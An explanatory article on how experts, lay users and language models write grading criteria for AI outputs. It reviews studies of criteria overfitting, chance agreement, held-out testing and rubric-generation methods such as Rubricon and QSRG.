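The outputs probably led to both criteria. Szymanski and colleagues think teachers added criteria about hints to discourage the full answers they often saw in the outputs. GPT-4o, however, wrote a criterion that rewards much the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a better one, that the response should give guidance without solving the whole problem. This criterion nearly restates the prompt, which was the safer approach in this case.

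Experts also contradicted each other, which the paper doesn't discuss. One teacher didn't want the answer to describe the function of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions an equation has. Another required the answer to cover the discriminant's implications. It's hard to see how an answer could satisfy both teachers. Someone who collected criteria from several experts would have to resolve such conflicts before using the criteria, as they would with a model's.

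### Features that everyone picked up

The outputs influenced the experts too. After reading the outputs, all three groups wrote criteria about features they had just seen, such as headings, bullet points, worked examples and an encouraging tone. The dietitians and teachers had written no criteria about visual formatting before this, but wrote sixteen between them afterwards.

Szymanski and colleagues explain this as belief updating. People revise their standards when they get new information, and everyone had read the same three outputs, so their standards shifted in similar directions. They also ask how much of the change is overfitting to those outputs.

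Agreement between people and models on criteria may be weaker evidence when they have read the same outputs than when they have seen none. Suppose a dietitian and a model both require a bulleted list. They reached this requirement independently if neither has seen an output, but they may be copying the format if both have just read an answer with a bulleted list.

For formatting, there is some independent support. Lay users asked for bullet points and clear headings before they had seen any outputs, so the experts had probably noticed something that readers do want. Other criteria look more like accidents of the sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet required the hint to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, because that is how the outputs solved the equation, which at that point read

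$$
\frac{3x-2}{4} = \frac{7}{2} - 5.
$$

But the student could just as well simplify the right-hand side to $-3/2$ first. A response that suggested this would fail even though it is a good hint.

The researchers also suggest that reading outputs may have narrowed people's focus, since they wrote fewer new criteria on some topics. The dietitians' criteria about follow-up questions, for instance, fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The simpler explanation is that people had already written the criteria they wanted on those topics. Some of the new criteria may also have come from having another fifteen minutes to think. Testing this would have required a group that got the extra time but no outputs.

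### How much the study can tell us

Each group had only five authors per field, so one dietitian who writes a lot can noticeably shift an average. The examples are more informative than the counts because they show what people were reacting to, but they can't show how common each reaction is. The study also covers only six prompts in two fields.

The comparison between people and models wasn't quite even, because the people got more guidance. The researchers told participants that criteria should serve as rules or guidelines, and asked them questions such as what specific type of information the answer should include. The models got one short prompt asking for one-sentence true/false statements, with no mention of specific information. The researchers kept this prompt minimal to see how models behave by default, and they acknowledge that a more structured prompt could lead to different criteria.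 So the finding that models write generic criteria applies to models of that period given almost no guidance.

A bigger gap is that nobody used the criteria to grade anything. The study shows that experts, lay users and models write different criteria, but not whose criteria lead to better scores. The researchers also didn't test the workflow they recommend, and between versions of the paper their advice changed from having models write criteria mainly after seeing outputs to having them write criteria beforehand.

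The study also shows that expertise in a field doesn't make someone good at writing criteria. Participants could say what they liked or disliked about an output, but often struggled to turn this into a clear criterion that a judge could check. The same group saw a similar problem in 2025, during twelve weeks with a team building a chatbot that gives teaching advice to university staff. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* reports that the teaching experts had trouble designing criteria because they knew little about AI, and that repetitive tasks tired them.

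### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models, but several studies address parts of the question.

Shah and colleagues tested whether who writes the rubric affects the scores. For each medical visit, they ranked ten Hyperscribe outputs using rubrics from two clinicians and one from o3, and they repeated this for seven versions of Hyperscribe. For the first four versions, the rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (median tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than with those from o3's rubric (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 between the clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between the clinicians and o3.

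Changes in the outputs probably explain why the model appears to have caught up. Median scores rose from about 84% to about 95%, which left less to tell the outputs apart, and the clinicians began to agree less with each other. The researchers think the model's rubrics also improved, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and that rubric was used to score all seven versions. The small rise in agreement with clinicians therefore probably came from the outputs too.

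Two features of the study made agreement easier. First, every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the patient's chart, and the typical clinician's rubric had only five criteria in total. Second, the task was to record what was said during a visit, so the transcript contained most of what a good output needed. A model that stays close to its source material should do well at that, but it would be at more of a disadvantage with the breakfast question, where the sugar limit isn't in the prompt.

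A small experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that it is hard to add useful detail to criteria automatically. Judges agreed more closely with human graders when the experts' criteria included short, concrete examples, such as the name of a policy or a study. When a model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 20%. The researchers think these additions shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

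Newer models working from the question alone still miss much of what experts ask for. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for health questions from HealthBench and research tasks from ResearchRubrics. Its rubrics shared few words with the human-written ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. They came closer when the model first read human-written rubrics for similar questions, which supports the idea that the minimal prompt accounts for part of the 2024 result.

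The closest thing to an update is *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers had three recent models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, write criteria for 105 HealthBench questions. They then had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to meet all of a model's criteria, and counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answers met that the original answers had not.

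Answers edited to meet all of Opus 5's criteria then met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed, or about one in nine. Criteria from the other two models produced no significant gain.

Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra changed its answers to fail all of a model's criteria, the answers stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Some of this loss is expected, because an answer that fails a whole list of sensible requirements is probably bad in every way. But the pattern also fits the earlier findings that models and experts largely agree on the basics, which a decent answer already covers, and differ on what such an answer still lacks.

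This doesn't prove that the physicians were right and the models wrong. Answers edited to meet all of the physicians' criteria also scored little better on the models' criteria. Skalnes and colleagues had only one set of physicians' rubrics for these questions, so we don't know how much two physicians would have differed. They could have differed a lot, judging by the dietitians' protein minimums and the teachers' views on the discriminant.

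## Overfitting: criteria that fit the outputs at hand

Experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria about features of the outputs they had just read. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The comparison is only an analogy, because they did not test whether the criteria worked less well on new outputs. Other researchers have tested for such a drop, mostly with judge prompts they tuned on graded outputs, and their results range from a large drop to none.

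### Measuring the gap

Overfitting of criteria shows up as a difference between two agreement figures. Let $A_{\text{used}}$ be the share of outputs on which the criteria agree with the reference judgement, among the outputs the author worked from, and let $A_{\text{new}}$ be the same share among new outputs. Then

$$
\text{gap} = A_{\text{used}} - A_{\text{new}}.
$$

The reference judgement is a verdict from a person or a factual check, such as a dietitian's pass or fail or the result of a software test. If the criteria agree with the dietitian on 18 of the 20 answers the criteria writer read and on 14 of 20 new ones, the gap is 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points.

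Criteria can have a small gap and still be poor. Criteria that agree with the dietitian on 55% of both sets have no gap but are barely better than guessing. A large gap doesn't prove overfitting either, because the new answers may be harder to grade. One way to check is to apply prompt-only criteria, whose author saw neither set, to both sets. If their agreement also drops by 15 points, overfitting can explain only about 5 points of the 20-point gap.

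Agreement among judges can't replace the reference judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with people didn't improve along with it. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower than after similar edits to randomly chosen parts, though those differences could be due to chance.

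### What counts as a new output

A criterion can work on new outputs from the same models but fail on outputs from a different model or for a different task. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a criterion that a hint should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. The models that produced the original hints would probably multiply by 4 again, so the criterion would seem to work on more of their outputs. But it would fail good hints from a model that starts another way, and multiplying by 4 might be irrelevant to a different equation.

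That last failure is harmless if the author uses the criterion only for the prompt it was written for, but it matters when a team derives general criteria from a few tasks and applies them to many.

The right test for overfitting depends on what the criteria are for. A developer who monitors one chatbot mostly needs criteria that work on new outputs from the same model, at least until the next upgrade, but someone building a benchmark to rank models needs criteria that work on other models' outputs from the start.

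### How overfitting differs from drift and anchoring

Criteria drift is a change in what a grader wants, while overfitting concerns how well criteria work on other outputs. Either can happen without the other. A developer who sees "#Nike" in an output and decides to ban the # symbol has changed their criteria, but the new rule may work just as well on the next thousand tweets. A program that tries twenty versions of a check and keeps the best one can overfit even if the developer's criteria stay the same.

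Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or example a person sees. Suppose a dietitian reads three answers that recommend cereals with about 30% of the daily value for added sugar, and then sets the limit at 25% instead of the 20% they would otherwise have chosen. Researchers could test for anchoring by showing different answers to different dietitians and comparing the limits they set. They could test for overfitting by applying the limit to new answers and comparing the verdicts with a reference judgement. Anchoring can cause overfitting, but an anchored limit may still work well.

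### Chance selection

Criteria can fit a small set of outputs by luck. Suppose a developer has graded 16 outputs, half of them good, and a useless criterion passes or fails each one on a coin flip. On average it agrees with the developer on 8. The probability that it agrees on 12 or more is

$$
P(X \ge 12) = \frac{1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1}{2^{16}} = \frac{2517}{65536} \approx 0.038,
$$

where the numbers on top count the ways to agree on exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 outputs. A risk of 4% may seem acceptable. But if the developer tries 20 such criteria independently, the probability that at least one of them does this well is

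$$
1 - (1 - 0.038)^{20} \approx 0.54.
$$

More often than not, the developer will find a criterion that matches at least 75% of their grades but has nothing to do with quality. On average, the best of the 20 criteria agrees with the developer on about 73% of the graded outputs, but on only 50% of new ones.

With 100 graded outputs, a criterion that judges by coin flip has about a 3 in 10 million chance of reaching 75% agreement with the grades, and trying 20 such criteria raises the chance that any of them does to only about 6 in a million. The best of the 20 would show around 59% agreement, slightly above its true rate of 50%, but few developers would mistake it for a good criterion.

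Real candidates should do better than coin flips, so less of their agreement comes from luck. They also tend to resemble each other. Twenty versions of a hashtag check will mostly search for the same character, so they have fewer than twenty independent chances to agree by luck. The calculation is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one.

EvalGen is vulnerable to overfitting because its final report card measures the chosen checks against the same grades used to select them. A good result may be partly luck, particularly if the user graded only a few outputs. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the user's effort and thorough verification, since a user who graded every output wouldn't need the checks.

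A revised prompt can also score higher by luck because the judge's scores vary between runs. While preparing *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training language models, researchers revised a judge prompt about 50 times with the help of a Claude model. Agreement with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. However, kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. The total rise of 0.18 is larger than that, but if the team had kept whichever revision scored highest, they would partly have been choosing lucky runs. They tested one change at a time, didn't act on small changes in kappa, and tried revisions on additional items. They also rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason, a useful check because it doesn't depend on sample size.

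### The same problem in statistics

Researchers in other fields have long faced the problem of testing an idea on the data that suggested it. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", describes scientists who look at their results, think of a hypothesis that fits, and then present it as if they had predicted the results. Those results can't independently test the hypothesis, because the scientists chose it to match them. A team makes the same mistake if it writes criteria from 16 outputs and reports agreement on those 16 as evidence that the criteria work. Getting an idea from data is fine as long as the researcher says so and tests it on new data.

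*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why the calculation with 20 candidates applies even to a developer who writes only one criterion. A researcher may run a single analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. In the same way, a developer might write a criterion about headings because the bad outputs happened to lack them, but would have written one about length if the bad outputs had happened to be long. The developer never tried the other criteria, so nobody can count them and correct for them.

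Choices about how to measure agreement can also inflate it. In its test on RubricBench, *Rubricon* counts a comparison only if a rubric's scores for the two outputs differ by more than 0.10. This keeps between 1,576 and 2,133 of 3,441 comparisons, depending on the method used to write the rubrics. Dropping near-ties is reasonable, but thresholds of 0.05 or 0.20 would be reasonable too. A team that tried all three and reported the best result would overstate its rubrics' accuracy.

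Held-out data helps detect overfitting, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows this with simulated data in which the labels are random, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who uses the held-out data to help choose variables still gets more than 60% on it. Similarly, a team that checks every revision of its criteria on the same 30 held-out outputs and keeps the revisions that score higher gradually fits its criteria to those outputs.

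One solution is to limit what the analyst learns from the held-out data. A program compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. This needs a lot of data, so it would probably be of little use with 30 outputs. A small team would do better to save a second set of outputs and use it once, at the end.

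### Shared omission

Reading more outputs reduces the role of luck, but it can't reveal something that all of them leave out. Suppose the model's answers to the breakfast question never warn that people who take insulin risk low blood sugar if they cut carbohydrates sharply. An author who gets criteria only from these answers won't require the warning, no matter how many answers they read.

This error may not lower agreement on new answers from the same model. The warning is missing from all of those answers, so it doesn't affect how a dietitian ranks them. The criteria could agree with the dietitian on 90% of the original pairs and 90% of new ones. The error shows only when another model gives the warning and the dietitian prefers its answer because of it, since the criteria ignore the warning.

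It also matters whether the dietitian ranks answers or passes and fails them. A dietitian who fails every answer without the warning will disagree with the criteria from the start. Agreement is then low on both old and new outputs, so there is again no gap. The table compares this case with a criterion that got through by luck:

| Test | Criterion chosen by luck | Criteria that lack the warning |
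| --- | --- | --- |
| Original outputs, ranked | High agreement | Agreement can be high |
| New outputs from the same model, ranked | Agreement falls | Agreement can stay high |
| Outputs from two models, only one of which gives the warning, ranked | Agreement falls | Agreement falls |
| Original outputs, passed or failed by someone who requires the warning | Agreement may be high | Agreement is low |

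Even a careful reader can't detect some faults from the output alone. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tuned judges of AI-written code changes at Meta. In one experiment, the reference judgement came from software tests that the judge wasn't given. The researchers told a second model whether each change had passed and asked it to explain the result using only the information the judge had. It could explain all 72 passes but couldn't explain 12 of the 13 failures, because the code looked correct.

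People did little better. Two teams of engineers, who didn't know the results, reviewed 25 failures that the teacher had given up on. One team identified two as incorrect and the other three. An author who writes criteria from such failures has no real fault to describe and may settle on a coincidence, such as the length of the code. Shahidi and colleagues therefore drop examples that the teacher can't explain before they tune the judge. If there are many such examples, they recommend giving the judge more information, since a better prompt wouldn't help.

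### What researchers have measured

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative direct measurement of overfitting in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They needed a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a text conveyed a given set of facts. They graded 540 outputs themselves and repeatedly revised the prompt for their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to match those grades. They then tested the final prompt with DeepSeek and three other models, on the same 540 outputs and on 108 held-out ones.

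The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily:

| Judge | 540 tuning outputs | 108 held-out outputs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.205 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.005 |
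| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | −0.050 |

The other judges did about as well on the held-out outputs as on the 540 outputs, so the held-out ones weren't generally harder to grade. All the judges had the same prompt, so its wording alone can't explain DeepSeek's drop. Perhaps the revisions corrected particular mistakes that DeepSeek made on the 540 outputs, and these corrections didn't carry over to new outputs. The researchers also see the drop as a sign of overfitting. Still, 108 outputs is a modest sample, and DeepSeek's exact matches fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

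The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The study tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. Altered facts lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points compared with true ones in DeepSeek's ratings, but by only 0.049 in Kimi's.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a bigger drop in agreement with human experts, from a smaller tuning set. A judge of code quality, tuned on 15 code directories, gave exactly the same score as the experts on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, which includes those 15, it did so on 51.9%. If the judge still matched the experts on 12 of the original 15, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

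But the reference judgement changed too. Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may be disagreement between two models. (The paper also gives the size of the tuning set as 10 in one place.) Wahi held out cases when tuning other prompts, but most of these sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

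Shahidi and colleagues tested what happens when the system that produces the outputs changes. Their old judge came from an earlier version of a coding agent's workflow, and they retuned it on 125 more recent code changes. The reference judgement was whether developers had accepted or abandoned each change. On 17 held-out recent changes, the retuned judge was correct on 13 and the old one on 10. On 16 older changes, the retuned judge was correct on only 8 and the old one on 12.

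These differences rest on three or four code changes each, and random guessing would get 12 or more out of 16 right about 4% of the time. The researchers also say that the old judge was tuned on the older changes, which would have given it an advantage on them. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if each judge fits its own period. It also complicates regrading saved outputs to detect drift, because a retuned judge may score old outputs badly even if the standard hasn't changed.

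Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, found no such gap. They had a model study wrong solutions to technical problems, usually with the correct answers beside them, and write a checklist of about 250 errors for each field. If the checklists had overfitted, they should have caught more of the wrong solutions they came from than new ones. They caught fewer:

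| Field | Wrong solutions caught, original set | Wrong solutions caught, new set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 44% | 63% |
| Maths | 43% | 61% |
| Chemical engineering | 66% | 83% |

The original solutions were probably harder to judge in maths and chemical engineering, since a judge without a checklist also caught errors in fewer of them. Weir and colleagues conclude that the checklists generalize well, but that the judge often can't find an error again without the correct answer. The second conclusion weakens the first, because if a judge can't apply a criterion even to the solution it was written from, the criterion may be too specific without causing a gap in detection between the original solutions and new ones.

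### From copied features to wrong verdicts

Szymanski and colleagues advise against having models write criteria after seeing outputs, partly because of the risk of overfitting. The argument has three premises:

1. Models copy visible features of the outputs into their criteria.
2. Copied features miss what is absent from the outputs and endorse the errors in them.
3. Criteria like these misjudge new outputs.

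Models copied features in 2024, as in GPT-4o's criterion on hydration, but nobody had asked them to look for faults. A model that has to explain why one output is better than another can't just describe what both contain. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained with criteria from such comparisons scored 54.0 and 55.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 48.1 when the criteria came from single outputs. These scores measure the trained models, not the accuracy of the criteria, but they suggest that copying depends a lot on what we ask the model to do.

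Criteria copied from outputs are most likely to miss an omission when all the outputs share it. If the outputs differ, copying can expose the omission. For example, if one of three answers gives the insulin warning, a criterion copied from that answer will fail the other two. Copying can also produce a criterion that an expert would want. Before seeing any outputs, a dietitian required answers about the cereal to state its sugar content. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a similar criterion, but only after reading an output that mentioned the sugar.

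We also can't conclude from an omission that reading outputs caused it. The models in the study by Skalnes and colleagues wrote their criteria from the question alone and still left out much of what physicians wanted. If a model adds criteria copied from outputs to a list it wrote from the prompt alone, the longer list misses no more than the original did. The greater danger is probably that copied criteria treat errors as correct, because adding one can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, as when the criterion about multiplying by 4 fails a good hint.

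Copied criteria can misjudge some new outputs and not others. If every answer from a model recommends staying hydrated, a criterion that requires this raises all the scores without changing the ranking. But it unfairly lowers the score of a better answer from another model that leaves hydration out. A developer who grades only the first model might never notice the problem.

Some criteria drawn from outputs even work on other tasks. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derived criteria from only 70 pairs of outputs in which one was known to be better. On RewardBench2, a separate test of how well judges recognize good outputs, these criteria raised the score of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, by about 6.5 points to 80.9%.

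However, Xie and colleagues selected a varied subset of their criteria and grouped it under five broad headings. A criterion about multiplying by 4 would probably not survive this process in a useful form. Their result shows that general criteria can transfer, but the specific thresholds and exclusions that made the dietitians' criteria valuable are harder to transfer. For example, "Don't recommend the ketogenic diet" is useful for the man who wants to lose weight, but would be wrong for some patients with epilepsy, whose doctors prescribe that diet.

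The third premise therefore has the least direct support. DeepSeek's drop and Wahi's both involve judge prompts that researchers tuned to match grades. Asking a model to read three outputs and write criteria is a different process. A direct test would have the same model write criteria for the same tasks with and without outputs, then compare both sets with experts' grades on new outputs from several models. The model should get the same instructions and amount of time in both conditions, so that the only difference is whether it sees the outputs.

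## Writing criteria from outputs on purpose

Criteria drawn from outputs can overfit to them, but an author who sees no outputs has to guess which mistakes a model will make. EvalGen participants came across kinds of failure they hadn't expected, and one expert asked for allergen information only after reading an answer that left it out.

Outputs also show which criteria distinguish between answers. If every model advises against the cinnamon cereal, a criterion that requires this advice is correct but gives every answer the same points. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models tend to write criteria that describe a good answer in general terms, such as clarity and completeness, when the task requires criteria that separate two answers of similar quality. The differences between two such answers are easier to find with both at hand.

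In their survey, Chen and colleagues call rubrics "behavior-grounded" if they are built from past failures or from comparisons, and "task-grounded" if they follow from the task's requirements. In the 2024 study with dietitians and teachers, nobody told the models to look for faults. The methods below give the model a more specific job, such as finding defects or explaining a difference, and several test each criterion on outputs before keeping it.

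### How Rubricon builds a rubric

Rubricon, released in October 2026, starts with eight example outputs per task. Five come from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tkachenko and colleagues then build the rubric in four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics independently. Each time it sees the task, the stronger model's outputs and any expert material that comes with the task. The instructions warn that the outputs may not be correct and that the rubric has to work on future ones.
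2. The judge, GPT-5 mini, applies every criterion to all eight outputs, three times each. Rubricon keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the stronger outputs from the weaker ones.
3. Rubricon adds criteria in four ways, described below.
4. It prunes criteria that the weaker outputs meet more often than the stronger ones, and criteria that a model thinks a weak or evasive answer could meet.

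The first kind of addition, gap fill, takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. Prompt coverage breaks the task into individual requirements and adds criteria for any that the rubric misses.

In negative probing, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might not penalize. A reviewer model, which sees only the task and one bad answer, lists the defects, and another model call turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. In completeness probing, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, and a reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

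Rubricon then repeats the adding and pruning once, with the same eight outputs.

The selection and pruning steps both use the *strong–weak edge*. This is the share of verdicts in which the stronger model's outputs meet a criterion, minus the same share for the weaker model's outputs. With three verdicts per output, there are 15 verdicts on the stronger outputs and 9 on the weaker ones. Suppose the criterion is the limit on added sugar, and the judge passes the stronger outputs 12 times and the weaker ones 3 times. Then

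$$
\text{edge} = \frac{12}{15} - \frac{3}{9} \approx 0.47.
$$

A criterion that every output meets has an edge of 0. Rubricon prunes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10.

GPT-5 mini nearly always repeats its verdict on the same output, so the 24 verdicts give little more information than one verdict on each of the eight outputs, and the edge effectively compares five outputs with three. If the stronger model meets a criterion 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%, and the three verdicts on each output always agree, there is a 19% chance that the criterion's edge falls below −0.10 and Rubricon deletes it.

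The two kinds of probing partly address shared omission, because they look for faults and gaps beyond those in the eight examples. But the reviewer is also a language model, so if models generally miss the insulin warning, it probably will too.

One HealthBench task shows how the steps interact. A user writes that a friend ate peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is turning pale, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The selected draft had 19 criteria, and Rubricon added four. One of the added criteria required the answer not to state with absolute certainty that this is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it anaphylaxis outright and failed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it "could be" anaphylaxis and passed. This put Gemini's answer ahead, although Claude's scored higher on the physicians' rubric.

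Pruning then removed that criterion and six others, which restored the physicians' order. On eight new outputs, the correlation with the physicians' rubric fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after the additions, then rose to 0.93 after pruning. This is a single task chosen as an illustration, so the size of the jump doesn't mean much.

Rubricon also pruned the criterion that the answer must not reassure the user that they can safely manage the situation at home. Almost any answer meets this criterion, so it does little to help rank answers. But a developer who wants to catch the rare dangerous answer might want to keep it. Tkachenko and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every conceivable failure, and the final rubric in this example still requires the answer to tell the user to call emergency services.

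### Results on new outputs

The main test was rank correlation with expert rubrics on outputs from eight models not used to build the rubrics: two versions of GPT-5.2, two Claude models and four Gemini models. The next-best method on average was recursive rubric decomposition, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rubricon | Recursive decomposition |
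| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 28 | 0.424 | 0.394 |
| ACE (consumer questions) | 80 | 0.385 | 0.316 |
| PRBench (finance, law) | 656 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| HealthBench | 1,704 | 0.388 | 0.365 |
| Average | | 0.428 | 0.393 |

Rubricon leads on all four benchmarks, but not by much. On PRBench, for example, it leads by 0.019, and each score has a standard error of 0.011.

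A correlation of 0.428 is also modest, although it's hard to say how high it could go because each task had only one expert rubric. Two experts might not have agreed closely either. In the Hyperscribe study, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately.

When generating rubrics, both methods also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for PRBench and a human-written example answer for HealthBench. Only the ProfBench and ACE results show how the methods perform without such material.

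Tkachenko and colleagues also measured the average correlation after each step:

| After | Criteria per task | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting (average of five) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selecting a draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
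| Second round | 32.3 | 0.428 |

Negative probing produced the largest gain of any step, mostly because of PRBench, where the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.471. Picking the draft that best separated the eight example outputs added almost nothing. Pruning helped on average, but in the first round it lowered the correlation on ACE from 0.376 to 0.354.

Some of the improvement may come from having more criteria. When the researchers pooled all the criteria from the five drafts, with no probing or pruning, the average correlation was 0.402. But the pooled rubrics had about 103 criteria per task, and a judge has to check each one. Rubricon did slightly better with about a third as many.

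One variant that the researchers dropped showed overfitting directly. A model compared an output with an expert's reference answer and listed the output's flaws, and a second call turned these into criteria. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements, which would penalize other correct answers. The criterion about multiplying both sides by 4 had the same problem, but here the criteria overfitted to a good answer written by a person.

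The rubrics also worked well in training, a demanding test because a model in training has many chances to exploit a badly written criterion. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on health questions with each method's rubrics and graded it on new questions with the physicians' criteria. It scored 0.739 when trained with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 when trained with those from recursive decomposition.

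### What example outputs add by themselves

Every Rubricon draft was written with outputs in view, so these results can't show how much the outputs helped. A comparison with another system, the query-specific rubric generator (QSRG), comes closer to showing this.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected experts' preferences between two research reports on each of 5,651 questions and used most of them to train a rubric generator, QSRG. During training, QSRG writes a rubric from the question alone, and a judge scores both reports with it. QSRG gets a reward of +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller parts of the reward depend on the rubric's format and on a model's rating of its quality.

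This is a clever way to learn from outputs without copying them. The generator never reads the reports that its rubric will judge, so it can't turn their incidental features into criteria for that question.

On held-out questions, QSRG's rubrics favored the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the same model before this training and 60.8% for GPT-5. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts as a practical ceiling. But the reference judgement was a majority vote of three experts, and by their figures a single expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time (counting the expert's own vote), so the rubrics probably have more room for improvement than they suggest.

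Tkachenko and colleagues ran QSRG both from the question alone and with Rubricon's example outputs and any expert material added. Three benchmarks had no expert material, so the example outputs were the only addition:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Question only | With example outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE (correlation) | 80 | 0.225 ± 0.043 | 0.301 ± 0.038 |
| ProfBench (correlation) | 28 | 0.361 ± 0.082 | 0.267 ± 0.070 |
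| RubricBench (accuracy) | 1,147 | 52.9% ± 1.6 | 52.4% ± 1.6 |

The result rose on ACE, fell on ProfBench and stayed flat on RubricBench. Given the standard errors (the figures after ±), the rise and the fall could both be chance, and ProfBench has only 28 tasks. The correlation rose by more than 0.1 on PRBench and HealthBench, but on those benchmarks QSRG also received the expert's reasoning or the human-written answer, which could explain the increase.

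The comparison may understate how much example outputs help, because Lv and colleagues never trained QSRG to use them. Still, it gives no evidence that showing a model outputs is enough to make its criteria reliably better. Rubricon's larger gains came from telling a model what to look for.

### When the stronger model sets the standard

The strong–weak edge relies on the stronger model's answers being better. This is surely true on average for GPT-5.1 and a small Llama model, but Rubricon applies the edge to each criterion separately, and the two models also differ in ways that have little to do with quality. Suppose GPT-5.1 uses headings and writes at length, and Llama does neither. A criterion that requires headings would get a positive edge, and one that rewards short answers could get a negative edge and be removed, so GPT-5.1's style would become part of the standard.

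Shen and colleagues, whose filter Rubricon adapted, acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. In such fields, they recommend switching it off or checking criteria against several strong models.

The peanut example is a case of this. Rubricon deleted the criterion against stating a diagnosis with certainty because GPT-5.1's outputs broke it more often than Llama's. The deletion did no harm, since a person whose airway may be closing needs a clear answer. If the user had described a mild headache, the same rule could have deleted a criterion that a doctor would want to keep.

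The correlation with expert rubrics rose after pruning, so any distortion was probably not severe on average. But this test could miss a bias towards style. If models that write like GPT-5.1 also give better answers, a rubric can reward the style and still rank the models well. GPT-5 mini applied both the generated and the expert rubrics, so any bias it has could also make the two sets of scores more alike.

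RubricBench is a harder test because in many of its pairs the worse answer looks better. Rubricon was right on 59.8% of the pairs it didn't score as near-ties, barely better than the 59.3% for a Codex agent with no restrictions on how it built its rubrics.

All four researchers behind Rubricon work for Handshake AI, which developed it, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Even so, they describe the generated rubrics as far from perfect and recommend that experts always review and improve them.

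### Splitting criteria that are too easy

Recursive rubric decomposition starts from the idea that a criterion is too broad if many different outputs meet it. A model reads the task and eight sample outputs and proposes about seven criteria. If more than two of the outputs meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the breakfast question, "suggests a healthier cereal" might become one criterion about sugar and another about fibre.

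The method then discards criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weak model, Llama-3-8B, over GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejections, usually with about 20 criteria.

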